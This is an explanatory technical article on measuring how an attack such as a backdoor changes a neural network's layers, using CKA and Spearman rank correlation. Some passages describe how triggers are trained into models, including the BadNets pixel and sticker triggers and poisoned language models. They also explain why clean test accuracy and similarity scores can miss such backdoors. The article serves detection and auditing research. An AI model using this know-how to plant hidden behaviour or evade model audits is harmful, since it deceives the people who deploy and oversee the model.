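# Measuring how an attack changes a neural network's layers with centred kernel alignment and Spearman rank correlation

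## An original network and its altered copy

One way to study how further training, and in particular an attack, changed a neural network is to compare the original with the altered copy, layer by layer. The comparison uses two files of numbers, one for the original model and one for a copy that someone trained further. Researchers often compare them using two scores. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for neural networks. Spearman rank correlation measures how closely the rankings of entries in two matched lists of numbers agree, on a scale from −1 to 1.

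This situation is common because many organisations download models instead of training their own. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a US intelligence community research programme, describes an attacker who downloads a public model, trains hidden behaviour into it and uploads the result under a similar name. A suspicious user can often download the original as well. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same method of attacking coding agents, where a poisoned model file can lead to the attacker's code running on the victim's machine.

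### Layers, weights and activations

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a small image classifier in *BadNets*. The classifier takes a 28-by-28-pixel grey image of a handwritten digit and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit. It processes the image through a series of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a learned weight, adds the products together with another learned number called the bias, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

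Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2. Inputs of 1 and 0.3 give 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, which the neuron outputs. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.6, which is negative, so the neuron outputs zero. This output, called the activation, depends on the image, while the weights are the same for every image.

Four layers of the digit classifier hold weights. The first two are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image, and have 400 and 12,800 weights. The third has 512 neurons and 262,144 weights, and the output layer has 5,120 weights. One good reason to compare the networks layer by layer is that the third layer holds more than nine tenths of the weights, so a single measure of how far the weights moved could easily reflect that layer alone.

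A network produces activations only when it is given inputs. If it is given 1,000 images, the activations of the 512-neuron layer form a table with 1,000 rows, one per image, and 512 columns, one per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) of ways to compare networks, presents activations in this form.

### Fine-tuning, backdoors and triggers

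Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on labelled examples. Fine-tuning works the same way but starts from the weights produced by earlier training. It usually needs far less data and computing time.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In one of the attacks by Gu and colleagues, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images. They copied some of the training images, added the pixel, raised each copy's label by one (a 3 with the pixel was labelled "4"), and retrained the network on the enlarged set. Reese and colleagues report that an attacker can implant a backdoor either by training from scratch or by fine-tuning. Here we assume fine-tuning, so the attacked network is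 an altered copy in the strict sense. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) distinguishes "dirty-label" poisoning, where the attacker changes the labels, from "clean-label" poisoning, where the poisoned examples keep their true labels.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For the digit classifier it was above 99%. Two details matter when the rate is lower. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) counts only inputs whose true class differs from the attacker's target, since labelling a picture of a cat "cat" doesn't show that the attack worked. Ordinary confusion between classes can also raise the rate above zero. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), models trained on entirely clean labels still classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as "deer" and 6.1% of triggered dogs as "cat", so a rate of 6% would be unusual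 for trucks but wouldn't be evidence of an attack for dogs.

### Why test accuracy misses a backdoor

The usual check on a downloaded model is its clean test accuracy, the share of ordinary test images it labels correctly. The original digit classifier got 0.50% of clean images wrong on average and the backdoored one got 0.48% wrong, so choosing between them on test accuracy would have favoured the backdoored model.

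The results on traffic signs are a little less clear-cut. With a yellow square as the trigger, average accuracy on clean images fell from 90.0% to 89.3%, and the model classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average clean accuracy fell to 87.1%, and accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each class might have noticed that last drop, but would naturally have suspected poor training, since nothing about the drop points to a sticker.

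Clean test images don't contain the trigger, so they don't set off the behaviour. Adding triggers to the test set would help only if the tester could guess them. The TrojAI programme built some image models whose triggers worked only on one class of object, in one part of the image or in one colour, and others whose trigger was a tint over the whole image. For large language models, Reese and colleagues consider the possible text triggers too numerous for the traditional detection methods.

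A backdoor has to leave some trace inside the network, so one can look for it there. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit classifier that appeared only to recognise the trigger. In the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign model, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the image. Anyone with the model file can inspect the filters, but the neurons would have looked idle to someone who had only clean images to test the model with.

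### Batch normalisation

The digit classifier lacks one component that many larger image classifiers have, and that matters when comparing copies. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to make training faster. It keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and in a convolutional layer it works on each channel (the output of one filter) separately. In a finished network it does four things to every value in the channel:

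1. subtract a running mean, the channel's typical value;
2. divide by a running spread, the channel's typical variation (strictly, the square root of a running variance plus a tiny constant);
3. multiply by a learned scale, gamma;
4. add a learned shift, beta.

If the running mean is 4, the spread 2, gamma 1.5 and beta 0.5, then subtracting the mean from a value of 7 gives 3, dividing by the spread gives 1.5, multiplying by gamma gives 2.25, and adding beta gives 2.75. During training, the mean and spread come from the small batch of examples being processed, and the network keeps moving averages of both. After training these averages stay fixed, so the output for one image no longer depends on the other images in the batch.

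Fine-tuning can change all four numbers. It adjusts gamma and beta as it does the weights, in steps that reduce the error. The running mean and spread change because new data pass through the network, so a copy fine-tuned on darker photographs can have different averages even if its weights have hardly changed.

These few numbers can have large effects. Batch normalisation in the digit classifier's second layer would add only 64 learned numbers, two for each of its 32 channels, to the 12,800 weights. But in the example above, lowering beta from 0.5 to −2 and changing nothing else would raise the incoming value at which the channel switches on from about 3.3 to about 6.7, because the neuron passes on only positive totals after normalisation. In *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024) compared original and attacked classifiers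 using both CKA and Spearman, and singled out gamma and beta for study.

### Neuron 17 in both networks

Most work on comparing networks concerns separately trained networks, in which the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. In the digit classifier's 512-neuron layer, swapping the incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights of neurons 17 and 40 leaves the ten probabilities for every image exactly the same. That layer has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orderings, all of which give the same outputs. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the count for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹. Only the random seed determines which ordering a training run produces. Neuron 17 in one network may have the same function as neuron 301 in another, or may match no single neuron there.

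Fine-tuning a copy of a network adjusts each neuron's weights from their existing values. It doesn't reorder the neurons, so neuron 17 in the copy is the original's neuron 17 after more training.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that this holds in practice. The team paired each hidden neuron of one model with a similar neuron of the other, then used Spearman rank correlation to check whether the first was paired with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Among 21 language models with the same architecture, all 69 pairs with a common ancestor passed this test. One of these models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens (word fragments) than its ancestor Llama 2, an increase of more than a third. The probability of so good a match by chance was still too small for a standard 64-bit number to hold.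 Independently trained models showed no such match, including two that the team trained on the same data from different random starts.

The correspondence between neurons can fail, though. Anyone can shuffle the neurons of a finished copy without changing its outputs, and Zhu and colleagues point out that this defeats the simple version of their test. A neuron-by-neuron comparison would also show a huge change even though the network behaves the same. Some fine-tuning replaces whole layers. Gu and colleagues retrained the fully connected layers from scratch to adapt the backdoored traffic-sign model to Swedish signs, so neurons with the same number in those layers no longer correspond.

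Klabunde and colleagues note that most measures of similarity between activations ignore the order of neurons, because researchers usually take that order to be arbitrary. CKA is one of these measures. Comparing separately trained networks requires ignoring the order. When one network is an altered copy of the other, ignoring it discards known information about which neurons correspond, but also means that shuffling the neurons doesn't change the result. A Spearman correlation that compares two weight tables entry by entry depends on that correspondence and is worthless without it.

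### How much, where, and whether it is malicious

How much a network changed, where it changed, and whether the change is malicious are three separate questions, and the answer to one can be badly misleading about the others. People often use a single similarity score to answer all three.

The amount of change is a poor guide to harm. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took an image classifier trained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it for a benign purpose, reading chest X-rays. CKA between the copy and the original was 0.62 in the first layer and fell to 0.05 in the last group of layers they measured. By contrast, Reese and colleagues report that the weights drifted very little when they put backdoors into already trained models, and TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes Microsoft researchers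 who planted a backdoor in a language model by modifying a handful of dormant neurons. These cases involve different networks and different measures, so the changes can't be compared directly, but a reviewer who checked the most altered models first would probably reach the X-ray model before the backdoored ones.

The location of an attack's changes varies even within one paper. Gu and colleagues found filters devoted to the trigger in the first layer of the digit classifier. They found no similar filters in the traffic-sign models, where the neurons that tracked the trigger were in the last convolutional layer. They guess that the network has to build up its trigger detector over several layers because signs appear at many sizes and angles. The location of a change is also ambiguous because each layer works on the output of the one before, so an attacker who edits only the first layer's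 weights can change the activations of every later layer.

Malice is the hardest of the three, because many copies differ from their originals for reasons unrelated to backdoors. In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. All of them have different weights from their originals, and the paper asks how a user could tell whether an uploader had also added a backdoor.

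Even a model's behaviour can be misleading evidence of an attack. The TrojAI teams kept raising false alarms over models that were merely bad at telling two classes apart. They also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns from its training data and that an attacker could exploit just like a planted trigger. Detection was significantly easier when the teams had the original model, because they could search the difference between the two sets of weights for odd behaviour. A similarity score only measures the size of that difference, so a low score for an abliterated model only confirms that someone has altered it, which is already clear from its name.

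## Centred kernel alignment

CKA compares two layers without matching up their neurons. It first calculates, for each layer separately, how similar every pair of probe inputs (the inputs fed to both models) is according to that layer's activations. It then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. The same formula also works on tables of weights, but it was designed for activations. The linear version, which uses plain dot products, is by far the most common. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) said they knew of only two published papers on neural networks that had used any other version.

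### From activations to a Gram matrix

We run both models on the same n inputs and record one layer's activations in a table for each model, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The original's table is X and the copy's is Y. We then centre each column by subtracting that neuron's average over the n inputs.

A layer with two neurons, given four inputs, might produce a matrix X with rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), one for each input. Both columns already average zero. The dot product of two rows is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For inputs 1 and 2 it is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = −1. It is positive when two inputs lie on the same side of the average, negative when they lie on opposite sides, and zero when they are at right angles. The Gram matrix K = XX′ contains the dot products for every pair of inputs, where X′ is X with its rows and columns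 swapped.

Now suppose that fine-tuning tripled the first neuron's activations and left the second alone. The rows of Y are (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the two Gram matrices are:

```
K =   1  -1   0   0        L =   9  -9   0   0
     -1   1   0   0             -9   9   0   0
      0   0   1  -1              0   0   1  -1
      0   0  -1   1              0   0  -1   1
```

### HSIC and normalisation

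The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures how well the two Gram matrices agree. Statisticians introduced it in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Its usual estimate is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and H is the centring matrix, which subtracts averages. Multiplying a Gram matrix by H on both sides gives the Gram matrix of the centred activations, as Alvarez (2026) explains in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, so H changes nothing if the columns are already centred. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, describe what is left in simpler terms: write out each centred matrix as one long list, multiply matching entries and add. In the example, four products of 9 and four of 1 make 40, and dividing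 by 3² gives an HSIC of about 4.4.

That number means little by itself, because doubling all the copy's activations would quadruple it. CKA removes the effect of scale:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

The (n − 1)² factors cancel. K with itself gives 8 and L with itself gives 328, so CKA is 40/√(8 × 328), or about 0.78. Since the entries of a centred Gram matrix add up to zero, CKA is the ordinary correlation between the entries of the two matrices. Kornblith and colleagues point out that linear CKA equals the RV coefficient, which dates from 1976, before CKA was used on neural networks.

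Centring can change the result a lot. If the copy had added 5 to neuron 1 for every input and changed nothing else, the same calculation would give 0.03 without centring and 1 with it.

### The same score from the neurons

The second form of linear CKA never builds a Gram matrix:

CKA = ‖Y′X‖² / (‖X′X‖ × ‖Y′Y‖)

The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Y′X has one entry for each pair of neurons, one from each network, and each entry is the sum over inputs of the product of the two neurons' activations. In the example, all three matrices are zero off the diagonal. Y′X has 6 and 2 on its diagonal, so the numerator is 36 + 4 = 40. X′X has 2 and 2, so its norm is √8, and Y′Y has 18 and 2, so its norm is √328. The denominator is √8 × √328 ≈ 51.2, which gives 40/51.2 again.

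The two forms agree because they add the same terms in a different order. The numerator of the Gram version adds, over every pair of inputs i and j, the product of two dot products, each of which is a sum over neurons. Each term in the expansion is a product of four activations, those of neuron a of the original and neuron b of the copy on both inputs. Adding over the inputs first gives the square of the entry in Y′X for each pair of neurons.

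The Y′X form shows why linear CKA can't be negative, since its numerator is a sum of squares. Linear CKA is zero only if no neuron in one layer has any linear correlation with any neuron in the other. The Y′X form can also take much less computation. For 10,000 images and a 512-neuron layer, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries and Y′X has 262,144. For a convolutional layer with more outputs than there are images, however, the Gram matrix is smaller.

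### What the score ignores

The table shows the CKA between the four-input layer above and several altered versions of it.

| Change to the copy | CKA with the original |
|---|---|
| Rotate all four points by any angle | 1 |
| Reflect them, or swap the two neurons | 1 |
| Double every activation | 1 |
| Add 5 to neuron 1 for every input | 1 |
| Triple neuron 1 | 0.78 |
| Replace neuron 1 with nine identical neurons | 0.78 |
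| Multiply neuron 1 by 10 | 0.71 |
| Delete neuron 1 | 0.71 |
| Move input 1 from (1, 0) to (4, 0) and nothing else | 0.69 |

Rotations, reflections and reorderings of neurons don't affect linear CKA because they leave every dot product between rows unchanged. Centring removes any shift common to all inputs. Alvarez proves that the centred Gram matrix can be computed from the distances between the inputs' activations alone, so any change that preserves all these distances also preserves linear CKA. Uniform scaling changes the distances, but the normalisation cancels it.

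The changes in the lower rows do reduce the CKA score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that copying a neuron and rescaling it both change the weight of its pattern. In the table, for example, nine copies of neuron 1 have the same effect as tripling it. Moving only some of the inputs also lowers the score, and Davari and colleagues prove that moving a few inputs far enough can lower it drastically. However, different changes can give the same score. Deleting neuron 1 and making it ten times larger both give 0.71, and the score never falls below that however much neuron 1 is enlarged.

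CKA is unaffected by shifts common to all images, so it can miss changes to beta, the learned shift in batch normalisation, which adds the same amount to a channel for every image. If activations are recorded after batch normalisation but before the network sets negative values to zero, changing beta alone gives a CKA of exactly 1 at that layer, even if the change is big enough to make the channel output zero for most images after that step. The change can affect CKA only once the negative values have been set to zero. Changing gamma, the learned scale, lowers CKA unless it scales every channel equally.

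### Why ignore rotations but not every linear map?

The next layer multiplies the activations X by its weights W. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, where A is any invertible matrix (a linear map that can be undone), leaves the product XW unchanged. This is one argument for a similarity score that ignores every such map. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a common choice before CKA, has this property. It finds weighted combinations of neurons in one layer that correlate as strongly as possible with combinations in the other.

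Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score unaffected by invertible linear maps cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, if each layer's activations for different inputs are linearly independent. For example, suppose a layer of two neurons has activations (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for another. Multiplying these rows by the matrix with rows (5, 2) and (1, 1) gives (5, 2) and (1, 1), and a different invertible matrix would give any other two independent rows. The score must therefore treat all these layers as the same.

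The general proof works the same way. If X and Y each have n linearly independent rows, both can be made square and invertible by adding rows. Multiplying the inverse of the enlarged X by the enlarged Y gives an invertible A for which XA = Y. X and Y then have the same score against any third layer Z. With 400 images and the digit classifier's 512-neuron layer, an attacked layer and a table of random numbers could get identical scores. More inputs would help, but Kornblith and colleagues note that some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has examples.

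"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" argues that the scale of different directions in a layer's activations carries information. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching some directions changes what a network learns. Networks trained from different random starts also have similar large directions of variation. A score that ignores stretching can't distinguish two networks that agree only on these large directions from two that agree only on tiny ones.

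A similarity score can reasonably ignore rotations. They preserve distances between inputs, they include reorderings of neurons, and with the usual random starting weights a rotated set of activations leads to the same range of training runs. Ignoring uniform scaling seems harmless too. But a score shouldn't also ignore separate scaling of each neuron, because any invertible linear map can be broken down into a rotation, a separate stretch along each axis and another rotation. A score that ignored both rotations and separate stretches would ignore every such map, and the theorem would apply again.

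I find this argument convincing for separately trained networks, which the paper was about. It is weaker for an altered copy, because the copy starts from the original's weights rather than random ones.

Rotating the four points by 90 degrees moves input 1 to (0, 1), where the original network put input 3. If the next layer has kept its old weights, it will treat input 1 as input 3, even though CKA at the rotated layer is still 1. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a clean rotation by accident, but a score of 1 doesn't rule one out.

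### High-variance directions dominate

Linear CKA has a third form, which shows how much each direction of variation counts. A layer's principal components are its main directions of variation, each at right angles to the others and ordered by how much of the variance they explain. Let uᵢ be the pattern that the original's component i makes across the n inputs, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be its eigenvalue, which is proportional to the variance it explains. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for the copy. Then

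CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² × √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Each term in the double sum is a measure of how well two patterns agree, multiplied by the eigenvalues of both patterns. One of the CCA scores that Kornblith and colleagues tested is the same sum without the eigenvalues, divided by the number of neurons.

Because of this weighting, CKA can stay close to 1 after a serious change. Suppose neuron 1 gives 10, −10, 0 and 0 on the four inputs, and neuron 2 gives 0, 0, 1 and −1. Only neuron 2 separates input 3 from input 4. If neuron 2 instead gives 1, 1, −1 and −1 in the copy, inputs 3 and 4 have identical activations there, so no later layer that depends on this one can distinguish them. CKA is still 0.9998, because the eigenvalue for neuron 1 is 200 and the one for neuron 2 is only 2. If the copy had kept neuron 2 and replaced neuron 1 with an unrelated pattern of about the same size, CKA would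 have been about 0.0001.

Trained networks can be almost as lopsided. Nguyen and colleagues computed CKA between all pairs of layers within image classifiers of various sizes. In very wide or deep networks, many consecutive later layers looked nearly identical. A single principal component explained most of the variance in those layers, and the high similarity nearly disappeared when the team removed it. When one component dominates, CKA measures little more than whether that component matches between layers.

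Variation unrelated to the task can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) analyses two layers that are identical except that one also carries a lot of irrelevant noise. If the shared signal uses k directions and there are P inputs, CKA is at most roughly √(k/P). With 10 directions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1, even though the noisy layer still contains the whole signal.

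The weighting is well justified for separately trained networks, because Kornblith and colleagues found that such networks mostly share their largest components. In the 64-neuron layer just before the output, the shared part had about 10 dimensions, one for each class. A backdoor, however, may not be in the large components. If no probe input contains the trigger, trigger neurons like those in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign model stay at zero and add nothing to the Gram matrix.

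### The RBF kernel

A kernel is a rule for scoring the similarity of two inputs, and the dot product is one choice. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel uses exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two inputs' activations. The similarity is 1 at distance zero, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ. The bandwidth σ determines how close two inputs must be to count as similar. Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between the inputs' activations, so that multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same constant still doesn't change the alignment score.

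The RBF CKA score depends on the fraction chosen. For the copy with neuron 1 tripled, it is 1.00 with σ at 0.2 of the median distance, 0.98 at 0.4 and 0.87 at 0.8, against 0.78 for linear CKA. With a very narrow bandwidth, each input is similar only to itself, so both Gram matrices approach the identity matrix and the score approaches 1 for almost any pair of layers. A narrow bandwidth is more useful when there are many closely spaced inputs. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) shows that RBF CKA then depends on how each network stretches the space immediately around each input.

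RBF CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth grows. For small u, exp(−u) is close to 1 − u. Centring removes the 1 and leaves a term proportional to the squared distances, which give the linear Gram matrix. Alvarez shows that the gap shrinks with the square of the bandwidth, and that the bandwidth needed for the two versions to agree depends on the ratio of the largest distance between inputs to the median one. A layer with one very distant input therefore needs a wider bandwidth.

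### Why CKA is not a distance

Using 1 − CKA as the distance between two layers breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from A to C can't be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Suppose layer A has only neuron 1 of the four-input example, layer B has neurons 1 and 2, and layer C has only neuron 2. CKA is 0.71 between A and B and between B and C, but 0 between A and C. The distances from A to B and from B to C add up to 0.59, while the distance from A to C is 1. So if someone fine-tunes a model twice, the drops in CKA at each stage can't be added to get the total change.

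Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) fix this in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* by using arccos(CKA), which is a proper distance. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, so arccos(CKA) is the angle itself. In the example, the steps are 45 degrees each and the direct route is 90 degrees. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) uses this angle to treat a network's successive layers as points along a path on a sphere.

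The angle also spreads out scores near 1, where a lightly fine-tuned copy may well fall. A drop from 1 to 0.99 is a change of 8 degrees, while a drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is a change of less than 1 degree.

*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) studies another distance built from HSIC. The squared distance is HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L). It is not normalised, so a uniformly enlarged copy counts as different from the original. The distance has an unbiased estimator, while the paper proves that CKA has none. With few inputs, the standard estimate of CKA can be too high, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also warns.

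### The layer-matching test

CKA became popular largely because of one test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten 10-layer convolutional networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, excluding the output layer, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With a good similarity measure, this should be the layer in the same position.

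| Score | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.8 of the median distance | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.4 | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.2 | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC, without normalisation | 22.2% |
| CCA and its variants | 1.4% to 15.1% |

Guessing among nine layers would be right about 11% of the time, so the CCA family did little better than chance and sometimes worse. Linear CKA is linear HSIC with normalisation added, so normalisation accounts for the whole rise from 22.2% to 99.3%.

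This test compared separately trained networks, not a network with its altered copy. With a fine-tuned copy, the user already knows which layers correspond and wants to know how much each one has changed. Success at picking the closest of nine layers gives little guidance on whether a fall in CKA from 1 to 0.95 is large.

CKA's advantage over CCA also depended on the kind of network. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, trained to translate English into German. They recorded activations at four points within each sublayer. Every score did reasonably well at most of these points, and linear CKA matched between 73.6% and 95.6% of sublayers. The CCA score that differs from linear CKA mainly by leaving out the eigenvalues did better at three of the four points.

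## Spearman rank correlation between layers

Spearman rank correlation compares two lists of numbers by replacing each number with its rank, meaning its position when its list is sorted, and taking the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Unlike CKA, it can compare a network with an altered copy weight by weight, because the copy's neurons usually keep their numbering. Researchers also apply it to distances between inputs and to the pixels of explanation maps, and a fall in the score means something different in each case.

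### A worked example

Suppose a layer has five weights, and fine-tuning changes them as follows.

| Original weight | Copy's weight | Original rank | Copy's rank | Difference d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| −0.20 | −0.25 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| −0.70 | −0.65 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All five weights changed, but only one pair changed order: the third weight overtook the first. For n values with no two equal, Spearman's coefficient is

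ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here Σd² is 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The Pearson correlation of the weights themselves is 0.92.

The formula is a shortcut for the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The ranks 1 to 5 average 3, and their squared deviations from 3 add up to 10 in both lists. (For n ranks the total is n(n² − 1)/12.) If S is the sum of the products of matching deviations, the correlation is S/10. Expanding the squared differences gives Σd² = 10 + 10 − 2S. Here Σd² is 2, so S is 9 and the correlation is again 0.9.

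Equal values share the average of the positions they occupy. The shortcut is then no longer exact, so software correlates the ranks directly. Ties are common in networks. Rounding the digit classifier's 262,144-weight layer to 8-bit whole numbers, for example, leaves at most 256 different values, so many weights must be equal. Ties can also inflate the score. Standard Spearman gives 0.89 for the ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, but breaking the ties at random gives 0.8 on average. *Comparing RDMs*, part of the documentation for the neuroscience software package rsatoolbox, recommends using this average, written ρₐ.

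### Ranking weights

Spearman rank correlation compares a layer's weights in two models by putting them in a single list for each model, in the same order, then ranking each list and correlating the ranks. Kadir and colleagues did this for the layers of their original and attacked classifiers. A fall in the score means that the ranking of weights within the layer has changed. The comparison uses no probe inputs, so the user doesn't need to guess the trigger. However, the score uses only each weight's rank, regardless of whether the network's output depends on that weight.

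### Ranking distances between inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks pairs of inputs. Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced it to neuroscience in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), because the units of a computer model don't correspond one to one with the channels of a brain scanner. According to *The topology of representational geometry*, over 3,300 works have cited the 2008 paper, and neuroimaging studies commonly use Spearman correlation for the final comparison.

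A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) records how different a layer's activations are for each pair of inputs. The matrix is symmetric, so for n inputs only the n(n − 1)/2 entries below the diagonal are needed, which is 6 entries for four inputs and 499,500 for 1,000. To compare the original model with the copy, one computes an RDM for the layer in each model and takes the Spearman correlation between the two sets of entries. A fall in the correlation means that some pairs of inputs that were relatively similar in the original have become relatively different in the copy, or the reverse.

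In the four-input layer used for CKA, inputs 1 and 2 are 2 apart, inputs 3 and 4 are also 2 apart, and the other four pairs are 1.41 apart. In the copy, where neuron 1 is tripled, inputs 1 and 2 are 6 apart, inputs 3 and 4 are still 2 apart, and the other pairs are 3.16 apart. Inputs 3 and 4 haven't moved, but they have gone from joint farthest pair to nearest. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances is exactly 0, the Pearson correlation is 0.32, and CKA was 0.78.

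With so few inputs, one pair can change the score greatly. On real data, the choice between Pearson and Spearman may hardly matter. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) repeated an RSA of brain scans with Spearman in place of Pearson, and the results for individual brain regions correlated at 0.99 with the originals.

RSA and CKA use much the same information. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA with Euclidean distances depends only on the two Gram matrices. The squared distance between inputs a and b is K_aa + K_bb − 2K_ab, and squaring distances doesn't change their order. Like linear CKA, this kind of RSA is therefore unaffected by rotations, uniform scaling and shifts common to all inputs. Rotations do affect the 2008 version because, as Klabunde and colleagues note, it compared each pair of activation patterns by Pearson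 correlation. For example, rotating the four points by 45 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which doesn't vary across neurons, so its Pearson correlation with any other pattern is undefined.

rsatoolbox arranges the ways of comparing two RDMs by how much they forgive. The strictest is the plain difference between the distances. Cosine similarity forgives a change of overall scale, Pearson correlation also forgives a constant added to every distance, and rank correlation forgives any change that keeps the order, which makes it the "lowest bar for a relationship". Linear CKA also belongs to this family. The entries of an RDM aren't independent, because each input appears in n − 1 pairs, and correcting the cosine similarity of squared distances for this gives exactly linear CKA.

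Ranking makes RSA very tolerant of outliers. Suppose the copy moves one of 1,000 probe inputs extremely far from the rest, perhaps because it contains the trigger. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs involve that input. If their distances were spread evenly through the original ranking, moving them all to the top would lower the score only to about 0.996. Linear CKA for a 512-neuron layer would fall to about 0.02 or lower for a typical input. CKA is therefore the better choice here if outliers are meant to affect the score.

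A high RSA score also doesn't establish that two systems process their inputs in the same way. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) simulated two systems that received the same inputs, one basing similarity on the distance between inputs and the other on the angle between them. On simulated birds and bicycles, distance and angle happened to agree, so the two RDMs were highly correlated. On simulated dogs and aeroplanes the correlation was low, although neither system had changed. Pearson, Spearman and Kendall's tau (another rank correlation) all gave this result, so the choice of coefficient doesn't explain it. Such a coincidence is less of a worry for an altered copy of a network, because it shares its original's history, but its score can still depend on the choice of images.

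### Ranking pixels

A saliency map is a kind of explanation map that scores each pixel of an image by how much it affected the network's prediction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and after each step they compared the pixel rankings of the new and original maps.

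Guided Backpropagation, a popular explanation method, produced maps that showed no change however many of the network's layers were randomised. Two explanation maps can therefore have a high similarity score even when the network has lost everything it learned.

For two other methods, which multiply the input by a measure of the network's sensitivity to it, the rank correlation stayed high when the team ignored the signs of the pixel scores. When they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. If the scores of four pixels change from 4, −3, 2, −1 to −4, 3, 2, −1, for example, the correlation is 1 without signs and −0.8 with them. The sizes of the scores can stay similar because the image largely determines them. For example, a black pixel with value zero gets a score of zero whatever the network's weights are. Anyone who reports a rank correlation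 between maps therefore has to specify whether they took absolute values.

A fall in this score also gives little idea of how much of the network changed. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the correlation was already close to zero when only the last layer was random, and it stayed there as the remaining layers were randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomising the final classification layer lowered the rank correlation more steeply than the Pearson correlation. Whether a method passes the test can also depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

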